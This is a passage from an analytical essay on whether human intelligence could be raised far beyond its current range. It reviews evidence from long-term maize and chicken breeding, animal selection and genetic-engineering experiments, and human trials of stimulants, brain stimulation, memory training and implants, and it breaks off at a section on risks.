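Embryo selection therefore stays well inside the existing human range. It would move the child of average parents to about +0.5 SD. Even if both parents were at +4 SD and heritability were 0.6, their children would average +2.4 SD, and the best of ten embryos would average about +2.9 SD.

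The company's paper also tested for side effects, using about 5,700 American children and 20 psychological traits. Children with higher scores tended to have fewer symptoms of attention disorder and psychosis, and did not have significantly more autistic traits. This is reassuring for parents choosing between embryos, but a sample of that size should include only about one child with a score above +3.6 SD, and a child designed to reach +7 SD in ability would need a score of nearly +16 SD.

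## Animals bred or engineered past their species' range

Genome studies can examine human ability only within the range found in living people. Breeders have taken other species well past the best individuals they started with, so their records can show whether gains stop or become harmful beyond the starting population's range. The longest of these records is for a plant.

### A century of selection on maize

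The University of Illinois has selected maize for the oil and protein in its kernels since 1896. According to *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007), the breeders analysed individual ears each year and planted seed from roughly the best fifth. They kept separate strains for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein, and by 2005 the high-oil strain had reached generation 106. The table gives the gains in the high-oil and high-protein strains and, for comparison, in broilers (chickens raised for meat).

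| Selected line | Founding average | After selection | Generations | Gain in founding SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, high oil | 4.7% | 22.4% | 100 | 43 |
| Maize, high protein | 10.9% | 26.9% | 99 | 15 |
| Broilers, weight at eight weeks | 1.0 kg | 4.4 kg | about 44 | about 19 |

The maize SDs are based on Dudley's figures for generation 61, when the high-oil and low-oil strains differed by 14.1 percentage points, or 34 times what he calls the "standard error" of the founding population. That "standard error" is therefore 0.41 points of oil, and it must be the SD between ears, because *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* puts the founding population at 4 to 6 percent oil. The same paper puts the high-protein strain at 32 percent protein, which would make its gain 20 SDs instead of 15. An ear's figure is an average over many kernels,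 and averages vary less than single kernels, so 43 SDs between ears would be fewer SDs between kernels.

The high-oil strain's average passed 6 percent oil, the top of the founding range, after about six generations, with no sign of a barrier there. Oil rose by 0.22 percentage points a generation in the first nine generations and by 0.16, nearly three-quarters as much, in generations 59 to 100, when the strain was far outside the founding range.

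But later gains took much more selection. In the first nine generations, half of the chosen ears' advantage over the average carried over to their offspring, so each point of oil gained took a total advantage of 2 points. In generations 59 to 88, only 8 percent carried over, so each point gained took about 12. Some of the difference may be due to noise from growing conditions, since replicated trials still found oil highly heritable.

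Protein content in the high-protein strain rose faster after the breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, with gains going from 0.14 to 0.26 points a generation. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, so the extra supply presumably let variants for high protein show their effect. A genome changed to increase a trait may also need an environment that supplies more of what the trait requires.

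The low-oil and low-protein strains did stop changing. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the low-oil strain's halt to measurement, because oil had fallen almost to zero and breeders could no longer detect differences in oil between ears. It attributes the low-protein strain's halt to physiology, because a seed with much less protein would probably not grow. Selection for higher ability could stall as the low-oil strain did if a test can't distinguish between the best candidates.

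### Why the maize kept responding

Dudley estimates that at least 69 places in the genome affected oil content and that the favourable versions had a starting frequency of around 20 percent, which left a large reserve of variation for selection to use. New mutations added to that reserve. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, estimates that they add about 0.1 percentage points of heritability per generation, which is small but accumulates over a century. Part of the later gain therefore came from variants that no founding plant had carried. Editing a human embryo with variants from living people would use only variation that already exists.

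The maize also offers a rare test of whether additive effects continue past the founding range. In *The Genetic Architecture of Response to Long-Term Artificial Selection for Oil Concentration*, Laurie, Chasalow and colleagues (2004) studied the descendants of a cross made at generation 70 between the high-oil and low-oil strains. They let the descendants mate at random for ten generations, to break up blocks of neighbouring genes, and then found about 50 places in the genome where the variant a plant carried predicted its oil content. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, none accounted for more than 2 percent of the gap between the strains, and Hill reports that the effects were essentially additive.

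Dudley's average and spread suggest that most of these descendants had between 5 and 9 percent oil. The test therefore reaches about 11 of the founders' standard deviations above their average, not 43. This is still further beyond a founding range than any human genome study can reach.

Dudley, who also worked on the 2004 study, nevertheless thinks interactions between genes were important. If the genes' effects simply added up, crosses between high-oil and low-oil strains would have had oil levels midway between their parents', but they had less. Dominance, in which one version of a gene masks the other, could explain that result, but some crosses between different high-oil strains had more oil than the midpoint of their parents. Interactions may also have helped the breeders, because a variant that does nothing in an ordinary plant may have an effect once the rest of the genome has changed.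 Breeders can therefore make progress even when interactions make a prediction wrong, provided that they measure the plants and select again.

As oil in the high-oil strain rose from 16.1 to 22.4 percent of the kernel, starch, the seedling's main food store, fell from 43.5 to 33.6 percent. Some other component had to shrink as oil rose, because a kernel's contents add up to 100 percent, but starch fell by more than the combined rise in oil and protein.

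### Chickens

Researchers have maintained a 1957 strain of meat chickens without selective breeding, so they can raise it alongside modern strains. In *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement*, Hill reports that at eight weeks on modern feed, males of a 2001 commercial strain weighed 4.4 kg and 1957-strain males weighed 1.0 kg. On 1957 feed, the weights were 3.2 kg and 0.9 kg, so better feed explains only a small part of the difference.

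If the standard deviation (SD) of eight-week weights in the 1957 strain is about 18 percent of the mean, as it is for the strain's adult weights, the modern bird is about 19 SDs heavier. Breeders achieved this in 44 years, at roughly one generation a year. Online debates about enhancement sometimes cite a gain of 40 SDs, measured from the chicken's wild ancestors. For the gain over the 1957 strain to be that large, the strain's SD would have to be only about 8 percent of the mean.

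The gains had not slowed by 2001. When each strain ate the feed of its own time, the commercial birds' lead grew by 68 grams a year from 1957 to 1991 and by 82 grams a year from 1991 to 2001.

Selective breeding changed broiler chickens' bodies unevenly. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* reports that breast muscle grew from about 9 percent of a five-week-old bird's body mass to nearly 18 percent. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* describes how muscle outgrew the heart and lungs that supply it with oxygen, which makes the birds prone to ascites, a dangerous build-up of fluid in the abdomen. A chicken's heart weight increases roughly with the three-quarter power of its body weight, so a bird 4.4 times as heavy has a heart only about three times as heavy.

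Breeding also became harder. Growth and reproduction are negatively correlated in these birds, according to *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition*. Farmers restrict the feed of parent flocks because the parents carry the same genes for rapid growth as their offspring but have to live long enough to lay.

Some of these side effects were avoidable. Leg problems worsened while breeders concentrated on growth, then improved once breeders also selected for healthy legs. In a comparison by the breeding company Aviagen, 75 percent of 2005 birds had good legs, against 68 percent of birds from lines left unselected since 1972. Death rates by six weeks were similar, at 4.2 percent for the 2005 birds and 3.9 percent for the unselected lines. Aviagen sells the modern birds, so independent figures would be better evidence. In an independent trial, 3.6 percent of the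 2001 strain died by six weeks, against 2.1 percent of the 1957 strain.

Dairy cattle had a similar history. Annual milk yield in American Holsteins rose from about 6,000 to 12,000 kg in almost half a century, and Hill attributes about half of the increase to genes. Meanwhile, fertility fell by around 1 percent a year until breeders gave it more weight in selection. In both species, breeders corrected a side effect only after they had seen it in many adult animals.

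### Whether chickens are the wrong comparison

Readers of *How to Make Superbabies* and similar proposals disagreed about what we can learn about intelligence from chicken breeding. A wild fowl has to fly up into a tree at night, so natural selection was unlikely to favor a weight of 4 kg, and this left easy gains for breeders. One critic thought breeding taller giraffes or faster cheetahs would be a fairer test, because natural selection had already strongly favored those traits. If human intelligence is like a cheetah's speed, the easy gains may be gone.

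People have bred racehorses for speed for about three centuries, starting from an animal that already relied on running to escape predators. Hill found little obvious change in Kentucky Derby winning times since about 1950, and the race record dates from 1973. Greyhound times show a similar pattern. He considered several explanations, including weak selection, a narrow founding population and a physical limit on speed, and found none convincing. He favoured the idea that new mutations still arise but all make a horse slower, though he admitted this is close to saying that the horse has reached a limit.

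In 2015 Patrick Sharman and Alastair Wilson of the University of Exeter disputed the claim that racehorses had stopped getting faster. They analysed more than 600,000 race times from Britain, covering ordinary horses as well as champions and allowing for soft or hard ground. They found that horses were still getting faster, mainly in sprints. Elite times over middle and long distances seemed to be levelling off, but breeders might have caused this by shifting their focus to sprinters.

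In a 2023 study of 76,960 horses, Sharman and Wilson used pedigrees to look for genetic change and found slow genetic improvement in speed at every distance. The heritability of speed was about 12 percent in sprints and middle-distance races and 7 percent in long ones, far below the almost 50 percent that earlier researchers had reported for racing ratings and winnings.

Racehorses are poor evidence for a hard limit because breeding improves their speed slowly. If the chosen parents are 1 SD faster than average and heritability is 12 percent, each generation gains 0.12 SD. A horse generation takes about ten years, so breeders would have gained only about 0.7 SD between 1950 and 2008. Differences in weather, tactics and luck could easily hide a gain that small in a race run once a year. With the same strength of selection, a heritability of 25 percent and a new generation every year, chicken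 breeders would have gained over 14 SDs in the same period. The levelling at longer distances still leaves a hard limit for racehorses possible.

Trotting horses race in a gait that wild horses would abandon at such speeds, and their times fell by about 5 percent in the twenty years from 1976. This fits the critic's view that gains come more easily in traits evolution never selected for. Mouse litters seem to fit that view less well. Litter size is close to what natural selection acts on, yet a 122-generation experiment doubled it from about 10 pups to 20. However, the breeders brought in mice from other selected lines, and a wild mother might not be able to raise 20 pups, so this is not a pure test either.

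The critic is right that chickens can't show how far human ability could increase. But a useful trait has not necessarily reached its limit. As the evidence on common variants suggested, selection for human ability may have been weak or unsteady, or it may have favoured an intermediate level. Natural selection probably favoured an intermediate weight in chickens, and breeders still had plenty of room to increase it, though the increase harmed the birds' hearts and legs.

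### Selecting for brains and learning

Oil and weight are poor proxies for thinking. Biologists have also selected animals directly for brains and learning, but they changed these traits much less, and the experiments are better evidence about trade-offs than about the far end of a range.

In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selected guppies for brain size relative to body size. They let pairs breed, killed the parents to weigh their brains, and kept the young of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains. After two generations, relative brain size differed by about 9 percent between the large-brained and small-brained lines. Large-brained females did better at learning to tell two symbols from four, but males did not. In later experiments, large-brained males learned a maze faster, and large-brained females were quicker to relearn a rule after the researchers reversed it. The gain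 therefore extended beyond one task, although the biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether researchers could infer much about cognition from the number test.

The large-brained fish had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced about 19 percent fewer young in their first brood. A 2019 study of the same lines, which by then differed by 12 percent in brain size, found that large-brained fish in safe tanks lived 22 percent shorter lives than fish bred for small brains. The comparison did not include unselected fish, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from large brains shortening life and how much from small brains extending it.

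Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki offered fruit flies two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of them made bitter with quinine. Some hours later they offered both flavours without quinine, and bred only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter therefore left more offspring. The researchers switched the bitter flavour between generations to keep the flies from evolving a taste for one fruit.

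From about generation 15, the selected flies clearly avoided the flavour that had been bitter. After 51 generations, they learned faster and remembered longer, including with new flavours. They were also better at learning to avoid an odour paired with a mechanical shock. The improvement was fairly general for a fly, but every test involved learning to avoid something unpleasant.

Flies selected for better learning did worse in other ways in several experiments. When food was short, their larvae competed less well than larvae from unselected lines, even though they had nothing to learn. Adults lived about 15 percent shorter lives than unselected flies. Flies that other researchers had selected for long life learned almost 40 percent less well when young. These results fit the general trade-off argument, but a disadvantage that is serious for a starving larva may matter little to an animal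 with enough food.

In the oldest of these experiments, the psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding rats at Berkeley in the 1920s based on how many wrong turns they made in a maze with 17 choices. By the seventh generation the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" lines barely overlapped, and further selection had little more effect. A count of wrong turns can't fall below zero, so this narrow test left limited room for measurable improvement.

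In 1949 Lloyd Searle tested descendants of both lines on about 30 measures. The bright rats were keener on food, the reward in Tryon's maze, but they were not better learners in general. They did no better than the other line, and sometimes worse, in other mazes and when the aim was to escape from water. Tryon seems to have bred rats whose motives and temperament suited his maze.

Upbringing also affected how well rats ran mazes. In 1958 Roderick Cooper and John Zubek raised rats from a different pair of bright and dull lines in bare cages or in cages full of objects. Bright rats raised in bare cages did as poorly as the dull ones, while dull rats raised in full cages did nearly as well as the bright ones.

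### Engineered gains

Genetic engineering changes an animal in one step, whereas breeding takes many. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues engineered mice to make extra NR2B in the forebrain, where it stayed high into adulthood. NR2B is part of a receptor that strengthens connections between neurons that fire together, and it keeps the receptor's channel open for longer. Young animals have more NR2B than adults, which may be one reason they learn so readily.

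The mice remembered objects for longer, found a hidden platform in a water tank sooner, and learned to fear a place or tone more strongly. They also stopped being afraid sooner once the danger was gone, so they hadn't just become more fearful. These improvements are among the broadest in the mouse experiments, though all the tasks involved learning and memory.

In 2001, Min Zhuo and colleagues, including some who had worked on the original mice, tested responses to injury and found a drawback that the learning tests alone would not have revealed. The mice responded normally to brief pain but more strongly than usual to lasting pain from inflammation. The same receptor helps the brain adjust its response to injury, so this is a plausible case of pleiotropy. Alternatively, the mice may have learned better from pain without feeling more of it.

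In 2013 Steven Goldman, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues put human glial progenitors, the cells that give rise to the brain's support cells, into newborn mice. Human astrocytes, the star-shaped support cells, are larger and more complex than those of mice and can touch many more connections between neurons. As adults, the mice with human cells learned faster in tests of fear, place and object memory. Mice that received mouse glial cells did not, so the transplant operation is unlikely to have caused the gain. The mice had weakened immune systems so that they would accept the cells, and the experiment did not establish how the change affects health over a lifetime.

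In 2019 Bing Su and colleagues in China reported 11 rhesus monkeys carrying a human version of *MCPH1*, a gene involved in brain development. The monkeys' brains matured more slowly, as human brains do, but grew no larger. The five monkeys that lived long enough to be tested did better than ordinary monkeys on a short-term memory task, but the sample is too small to confirm the result or to show whether the gene contributed to the deaths of the others.

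In 2020, another group reported that marmoset fetuses given *ARHGAP11B*, a gene found only in humans, developed a larger and more folded cortex, the brain's outer layer. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, partly because they could not foresee how such an animal would behave, so nobody knows whether the larger cortex would have worked better.

In 2025, Debra Silver's group at Duke University reported replacing a stretch of mouse DNA that controls a brain-growth gene with the human version of that DNA. The mice grew a cortex about 6.5 percent larger, with more neurons, and its regions acted more independently. The same year, Robert Darnell's group at Rockefeller University gave mice the human form of the protein NOVA1, which differs from the mouse form by one amino acid, and the mice's calls changed. Neither change is evidence of greater general ability.

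Humans were an exemplar for both the glial mice and the *MCPH1* monkeys. The experimenters knew that the human cells and genes work in healthy brains far more capable than a mouse's or a monkey's, though not what they would do in the new host. No more capable species exists to provide cells or genes for enhancing people. Some animals surpass us in particular respects, as parrots and crows do in neurons per gram of brain, but they could be templates only for those features, not for general ability. The NR2B mice had a different kind of exemplar in young mice, which already have high levels of NR2B. Human adults could borrow from children in the same way, but children are not above the human range.

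### What carries over to people

The most encouraging result for enhancement is that maize and, apparently, chickens kept responding to selection at close to the original pace far beyond the range of their founders. This supports the additive model's prediction that existing variants can combine to produce a more extreme trait than any founder had. It also counts against the idea that gains must collapse soon after passing the most extreme individual alive.

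Breeders who went past a species' range had examples close to each new target. The high-oil maize advanced by about 0.4 standard deviations (SDs) of the founding population per generation, and each crop served as the example for the next. Breeders aiming for 20 SDs already had plants at 19.6 to measure and copy. Someone who edits an embryo to reach +7 SD in one step has no such example, and neither does someone using iterated embryo selection.

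Breeding humans the same way, at 0.4 SDs a generation, would take about 18 generations to move from the average to +7 SD, or some 440 years at 25 years each. It would also mean excluding most of each generation from breeding. The Illinois breeders discarded about four ears in five every year, and the guppy researchers had to kill their fish to learn which ones to breed from.

Animal records also end too early to reveal many harms that would matter to people. Farmers usually slaughter broiler chickens at about six weeks, so a strain could carry a severe disease of middle age without anyone noticing. A person enhanced at conception might live for eighty years. Traits that nobody thinks to measure are also a larger problem in people than in chickens. And a breeder who finds a bad side effect can return to an older strain, but nobody can do that with a child.

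## Human trials of drugs, stimulation, training and implants

Trials in adults avoid the long waits of a breeding programme and most of its irreversible mistakes, because researchers can test a volunteer two hours after a pill and the volunteer can refuse the next one. The gains have been tiny compared with those from breeding maize and chickens. But these trials can help show whether people who already perform well benefit less than others, which might be an early sign of a limit.

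### Too little dopamine and too much

Baseline dependence is the finding that an intervention's effect varies with how well the person performed before it. For stimulant drugs, the usual explanation involves dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. *Antipsychotic medications and cognitive functioning in bipolar disorder* summarises a model in which too little and too much dopamine both impair performance, so performance plotted against dopamine forms an upside-down U.

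If performance falls with the square of the distance between a person's dopamine level *d* and the best level *d\**, a drug that raises dopamine by *δ* changes performance in proportion to

$$2\delta(d^*-d)-\delta^2$$

The drug helps only people who start more than *δ*/2 below the best level. Anyone closer than that overshoots and ends up worse off.

Animal experiments partly support the curve. According to *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory*, activity in the monkey prefrontal cortex during memory tasks rises and then falls as stimulation of the D1 dopamine receptor increases. But *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility* notes that blocking D1 receptors throughout the body made rats worse at a memory task, while blocking them only in the prefrontal cortex did not. It argues for several differently shaped curves instead of one.

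Applying the curve to very able people also assumes that they already have about the best amount of dopamine. Researchers have often used working-memory span as a stand-in for dopamine, because brain scans of 11 and 22 people had suggested that the two rise together. Van den Bosch, Hezemans and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for absence of links between striatal dopamine synthesis capacity and working memory capacity*, scanned 94 healthy people and found correlations of only −0.07 to 0.04 between memory span and how fast one brain region, the striatum, makes dopamine. A link elsewhere in the brain remains possible. Still, if people with large memory spans gain nothing from a stimulant, we can't infer that they already had plenty of dopamine.

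### Stimulants in healthy people

The most studied drugs are modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, and methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), a treatment for attention disorder. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of single doses in rested adults. The table gives the average effects in SDs.

| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | Largest effect on one kind of task |
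|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.43, recall |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.28, updating items held in memory |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | None found | None found |

An effect of 0.21 SD would move an average person to about the 58th percentile. It would be about 3 points on an IQ scale, but the studies measured particular kinds of memory, attention and self-control, not general ability.

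One trial did test abstract reasoning. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020), 48 healthy men took a placebo on one day and a stimulant on another, with 16 men each on methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine. A day after studying a list of 72 words, the methylphenidate group remembered an average of 20.7 words on the drug and 14.1 on the placebo. Their reasoning answers were 74 percent correct on the drug and 68 percent on the placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. Modafinil had no significant effect on any measure. Sixteen people per drug are too few to detect an effect of 0.2 SD reliably, so a small gain in reasoning remains possible.

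A test can also miss a benefit if it is too easy. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports no cognitive effect across a wide range of doses, but participants' attention scores were at or near the maximum, so they had little room to rise.

### Whether the best performers gain least

*Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, concludes that modafinil and methylphenidate seem to help low performers more than high performers. In 2005 Randall, Shneerson and File found that modafinil helped students with lower IQs but not those with higher ones. In 2009 Martha Farah and colleagues gave amphetamine to 16 people and found that the weaker performers improved on one word puzzle while the stronger ones got worse.

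Test ceilings and regression to the mean can both create this pattern. If scores on two days correlate at 0.7, people who average +1 SD on the placebo day will average only +0.7 SD on the drug day even if the drug does nothing. That apparent loss of 0.3 SD is larger than the average benefit of methylphenidate. Sorting people by a separate measure, as the 2005 study did with IQ, largely avoids this regression effect.

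*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) is the most striking report of able people getting worse. Forty people took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions at least a week apart. In each session they tried eight "knapsack" problems twice, choosing items with different weights and values to pack the greatest total value under a weight limit. There are quickly too many combinations to try them all as the number of items grows, so a systematic approach helps.

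On methylphenidate, people spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem than on placebo and moved items in or out about six more times. They did not find the best solution more often, and the three drugs together slightly lowered the value of what they packed. Their moves were less productive on every drug, apparently because they searched more randomly. People whose moves were more productive than average on placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, and vice versa.

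Regression to the mean can't fully explain this reversal. Even if the scores were pure luck, people who did well on placebo would score about average on the drug, and the correlation between the two sets of scores would be about zero. For methylphenidate, it was −0.43. However, the individual estimates look unreliable, because people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, which acts on the brain in a similar way. The average drop in the quality of effort is better established than the reversal.

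Strong chess players showed a similar increase in effort without a clear loss of skill. In a trial that Andreas Franke and colleagues published in 2017, 39 tournament players took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine and a placebo and played 15-minute games against a computer. All three drugs made them think longer and lose more games on time, and their overall results did not improve. When the researchers left out the games lost on time, the players scored better on modafinil and methylphenidate. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* calls methylphenidate the more effective of the two.

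Testing whether a drug helps very able people less than ordinary people would take a much larger trial. If it helped ordinary people by 0.2 SD and very able people not at all, researchers would need about 240 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. 240 people is a tenth of everyone alive above +5 SD and thirty times the number above +6 SD.

### A world champion in mental calculation

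One experiment tested transcranial random noise stimulation on someone at the very top of a mental skill. This technique passes a weak, randomly fluctuating current through the scalp. The noise may push weak brain signals over the threshold at which neurons fire. Signals that are already strong enough would gain nothing and might get lost in the noise.

Krause, Dresler and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition*, tested electrical brain stimulation on G.M., a 46-year-old world champion in mental calculation. His scores exceeded the range of the IQ tests, so the researchers extrapolated an IQ above 160 (+4 SD). His task was to find one prime factor of a 100- or 120-digit number that was the product of twenty primes. In some sessions he received 20 minutes of current over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in working memory. In the others he received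 a sham, 30 seconds of current that imitated the sensation.

The researchers ran eight sessions over two days. A software crash spoiled one, and they stopped another because G.M. could no longer concentrate, which left three real and three sham sessions. His calculation times did not differ significantly between the two. His accuracy was almost 11 percent lower with the real current, but that difference wasn't significant either.

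Because nobody else could do G.M.'s task, the researchers gave an easier one to six Oxford postgraduates in mathematics and related fields. Each student did 40 multiplications, such as 669 × 86, on each of two days, with real stimulation on one day and sham stimulation on the other. They got 68 percent right with sham stimulation and 37.5 percent with real stimulation, which did not make them faster. Krause and colleagues suggest that the brain resists being pushed past its normal operating level and that there may be an upper limit to enhancement.

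G.M.'s results can't support that conclusion. Even if his accuracy had been lower under the real current in all three pairs of sessions, chance alone would produce three differences in the same direction one time in four. His calculation times are compatible with a change of about 0.3 SDs in either direction, where the SD measures how much his times varied from problem to problem. The paper also reports in one place that those times were slightly longer with the current, and in another that they were slightly shorter.

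The students' results are better evidence that this stimulation can do harm. All six got fewer answers right with the real current, and chance alone would produce such a uniform change, in either direction, about one time in 32. For the percentage of correct answers, an exact calculation gives about one in 16, which is slightly weaker evidence than the paper's approximation gives. A drop of 31 percentage points is also suspiciously large for a weak current, and small studies tend to reach significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect.

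The students' overall mathematics scores also ranged from the 68th percentile to the 99th, so not all of them were exceptional. More importantly, no ordinary people did the same multiplications with the same current. If the current would have harmed them just as much, the result has nothing to do with high ability.

Earlier experiments with students had better results. *Long-Term Enhancement of Brain Function and Cognition*, which covered 25 students, found that five days of random noise stimulation during training sped up arithmetic learning, with effects still present six months later. In *Transcranial random noise stimulation mitigates increased difficulty in an arithmetic learning task*, with 32 students, stimulation helped only when the task was harder. Both experiments used higher frequencies and measured learning over several days, which may explain why their students improved and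 the postgraduates did not.

Two other experiments fit baseline dependence more directly. Krause and colleagues describe a study in which expert pianists performed a sequence of keystrokes worse under one arrangement of a steady current, but not under the reverse arrangement. Neuroscience News' *Brain Stimulation Boosts Math Skills in Struggling Learners* describes a 2025 trial of 72 people in which random electrical noise over the prefrontal cortex improved learning in participants with weaker connections between the frontal and parietal regions, who usually learn mathematics less well.

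### Removing a deficit and raising the maximum

White (1998) argued from memory experiments and estimates of how much information the brain can process that many people may already function at or very near their maximum. If so, we should expect only modest gains, which would explain small effects in general. He also noted that enhancement is already an everyday event, since caffeine and sugar improve the retention of new memories.

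People differ in ability by several standard deviations, so if everyone had the same maximum, most people would be far below it. White's idea makes more sense if each person has their own maximum, set by their brain, and usually performs a little below it because of tiredness, distraction or illness. A treatment can then either reduce this shortfall or raise the maximum. If someone usually performs 5 points below their maximum, a treatment that only reduces the shortfall can add at most 5 points.

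This explains baseline dependence without supposing that human ability has a ceiling, because people who usually perform near their own best have little shortfall to make up. It also fits the cases where drugs work best. Modafinil helps sleep-deprived people more than rested ones. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that make dopamine, and *The effects of dopamine on digit span in Parkinson's disease* reports that dopamine drugs modestly increase the number of digits patients can repeat, with the effect depending on how well their memory worked before. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes magnetic stimulation of the brain as "counting up from negative up to zero", since people sometimes think at their best without it.

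The small effects of stimulants are therefore weak evidence about how far ability could rise. They fit White's hypothesis, but they would also occur if these drugs didn't act on whatever sets a person's maximum. Even if White is right about living adults, a person who grew up with a different genome might have a different maximum.

In a PsyPost article, the researcher Lynch gives his highest praise to enhancement that produces new capacities, such as repeating a whole conversation word for word. Decades ago, one student, without taking any drug, acquired a comparable ability to repeat digits.

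### How one student learned to repeat 79 digits

In the late 1970s the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson began reading random digits, one per second, to an undergraduate they called S.F. At first he could repeat about seven, as most people can. They lengthened the list when he got it right and shortened it when he didn't. After about 230 hours of practice over 20 months, he could repeat 79, far above any previous record on this test. If ordinary spans have a standard deviation of 1.5 digits, his was 48 standard deviations above average.

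S.F. invented his own method, with no example to copy. He was a keen runner, so he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a fast time for a mile. He remembered other groups of digits as ages or dates, then arranged the groups in a fixed order so that he could find them again.

The method let him store digits in long-term memory but left his short-term memory much as it was. Each group still had only three or four digits, and when the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six. His knowledge of running times and most of his practice didn't help with letters. Digit span predicts general ability among untrained people because they can't rely on such tricks. Once someone has learned one, a longer span no longer implies greater general ability.

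More general exercises have also done little to improve abilities unlike those practised. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications on working-memory training. People improved at tasks like the ones they had practised, but showed no convincing gain in reasoning over comparison groups that had also done some kind of training.

S.F.'s record shows that a person can pass the known human range without an example to follow. He succeeded because each attempt took a minute or two, gave an unambiguous score and did no harm if it failed. Attempts to raise general ability have none of these advantages. S.F.'s example still helped the next person. Chase and Ericsson taught his method to another runner, who eventually recalled more than 100 digits, and competitors in memory contests have since recalled more than 400 at the same speed.

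### Implants

Implants could in principle change the brain more than drugs or memory techniques can, but so far doctors have used them to restore lost functions. The main trials of memory implants involved epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to find where their seizures began.

In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with eight such patients. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories, and modelled the firing patterns that accompanied correct answers. When they played those patterns back as electrical pulses during a picture test, scores rose by about 35 percent. Using each patient's own successful moments as the template substitutes for an exemplar, but it can only make those good moments more frequent.

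The same year, Youssef Ezzyat, Michael Kahana and colleagues trained a program to detect when each of 25 patients was about to fail to store a word. Stimulating the side of the brain at those moments increased recall by 15 percent. In their earlier work, stimulation had improved memory when memory was working badly and impaired it when memory was working well, so the effect can depend on a baseline that changes within one person from minute to minute.

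Brain-computer interfaces, which let people control machines through implanted electrodes, also remain a treatment for disability in 2026. By early in the year, the American company Neuralink had enrolled about twenty people, most of them with paralysis, who used its 1,024-electrode implant to control computers. A Stanford team reported in 2023 that a woman who had lost intelligible speech could communicate through implanted electrodes at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation.

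Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is more interested in implants that would add fast connections between distant parts of one brain. His *Overview* estimates that existing implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. He gives no calculation for the million. For comparison, the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's two halves, has around 200 million fibres. He suggests that connecting two people's brains might take about a hundred times fewer electrodes, but he doubts that the link would help much with philosophical problem-solving.

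Going from Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes to a million would take about ten doublings. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled roughly every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, reaching a million would take about seventy years, though heavy investment could shorten that. In 2025 Ken Shepard's group at Columbia University reported a chip with 65,536 electrodes, but it can record from only 1,024 at a time. They tested it mainly in animals.

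More electrodes would also do more damage. Benson-Tilsen writes that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. If each of a million connections killed ten neurons, the dead neurons would make up under 0.1 percent of the 16 billion in the human cortex, but they would be concentrated in the regions the implant was supposed to improve. Connecting a brain to a computer instead raises a different problem, because nobody knows what the computer should compute to help a person think.

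### Whether a small gain could grow into a large one

Benson-Tilsen argues that the hard step is finding *anything* that raises general ability. He thinks that once researchers know why an intervention works, they can probably develop it into one with a large effect. If he is right, most of the difficulty of reaching +7 SD comes before the first small gain, and little of it comes at the edge of the human range.

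The trials support his view of the first step. Stimulants improve some kinds of memory and attention, S.F. got better at recalling digits, and implants restore lost functions, but none of these has clearly raised general ability in healthy adults. Stimulants also don't seem able to produce much larger gains. Reaching +7 SD from the average would take 33 separate effects of 0.21 SD, and the effects of drugs that act on the same few chemical signals can't simply be added together.

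Schooling is the best test of his second step, because it reliably raises scores. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of school adds between 1 and 5 IQ points. Even if every year added 5 points, a person would need 21 more years of school to gain 7 SDs. Researchers don't yet know whether schooling raises general ability or only the skills that tests measure. If it raises general ability, it is a counterexample to the claim that a genuine small gain can usually become a large one. If it raises only those skills, the first step remains as hard as Benson-Tilsen says.

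His argument also risks being circular, as he acknowledges, because if an intervention that stops at a few points doesn't count as having raised general ability, no trial could ever prove him wrong. His best example of a small gain that could grow is embryo selection, where the same knowledge that helps parents choose between ten embryos could guide much larger genetic changes. That argument depends on thousands of variants acting through many different features of the brain, which no trial of a single drug can test. An adult treatment would give a clearer answer if it raised healthy people's scores on many unpractised tests by even 5 points, because researchers could then increase the dose and see whether the gain grew.

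## Risks to the enhanced person, and how a first attempt could be tested

A volunteer who reacts badly to a stimulant can stop taking it, but a child born from an edited embryo keeps the edits for life. Making changes before birth is also the most developed proposal for reaching +7 SD, so the greatest risks would fall on people who do not yet exist.

### Why ordinary safety evidence runs out

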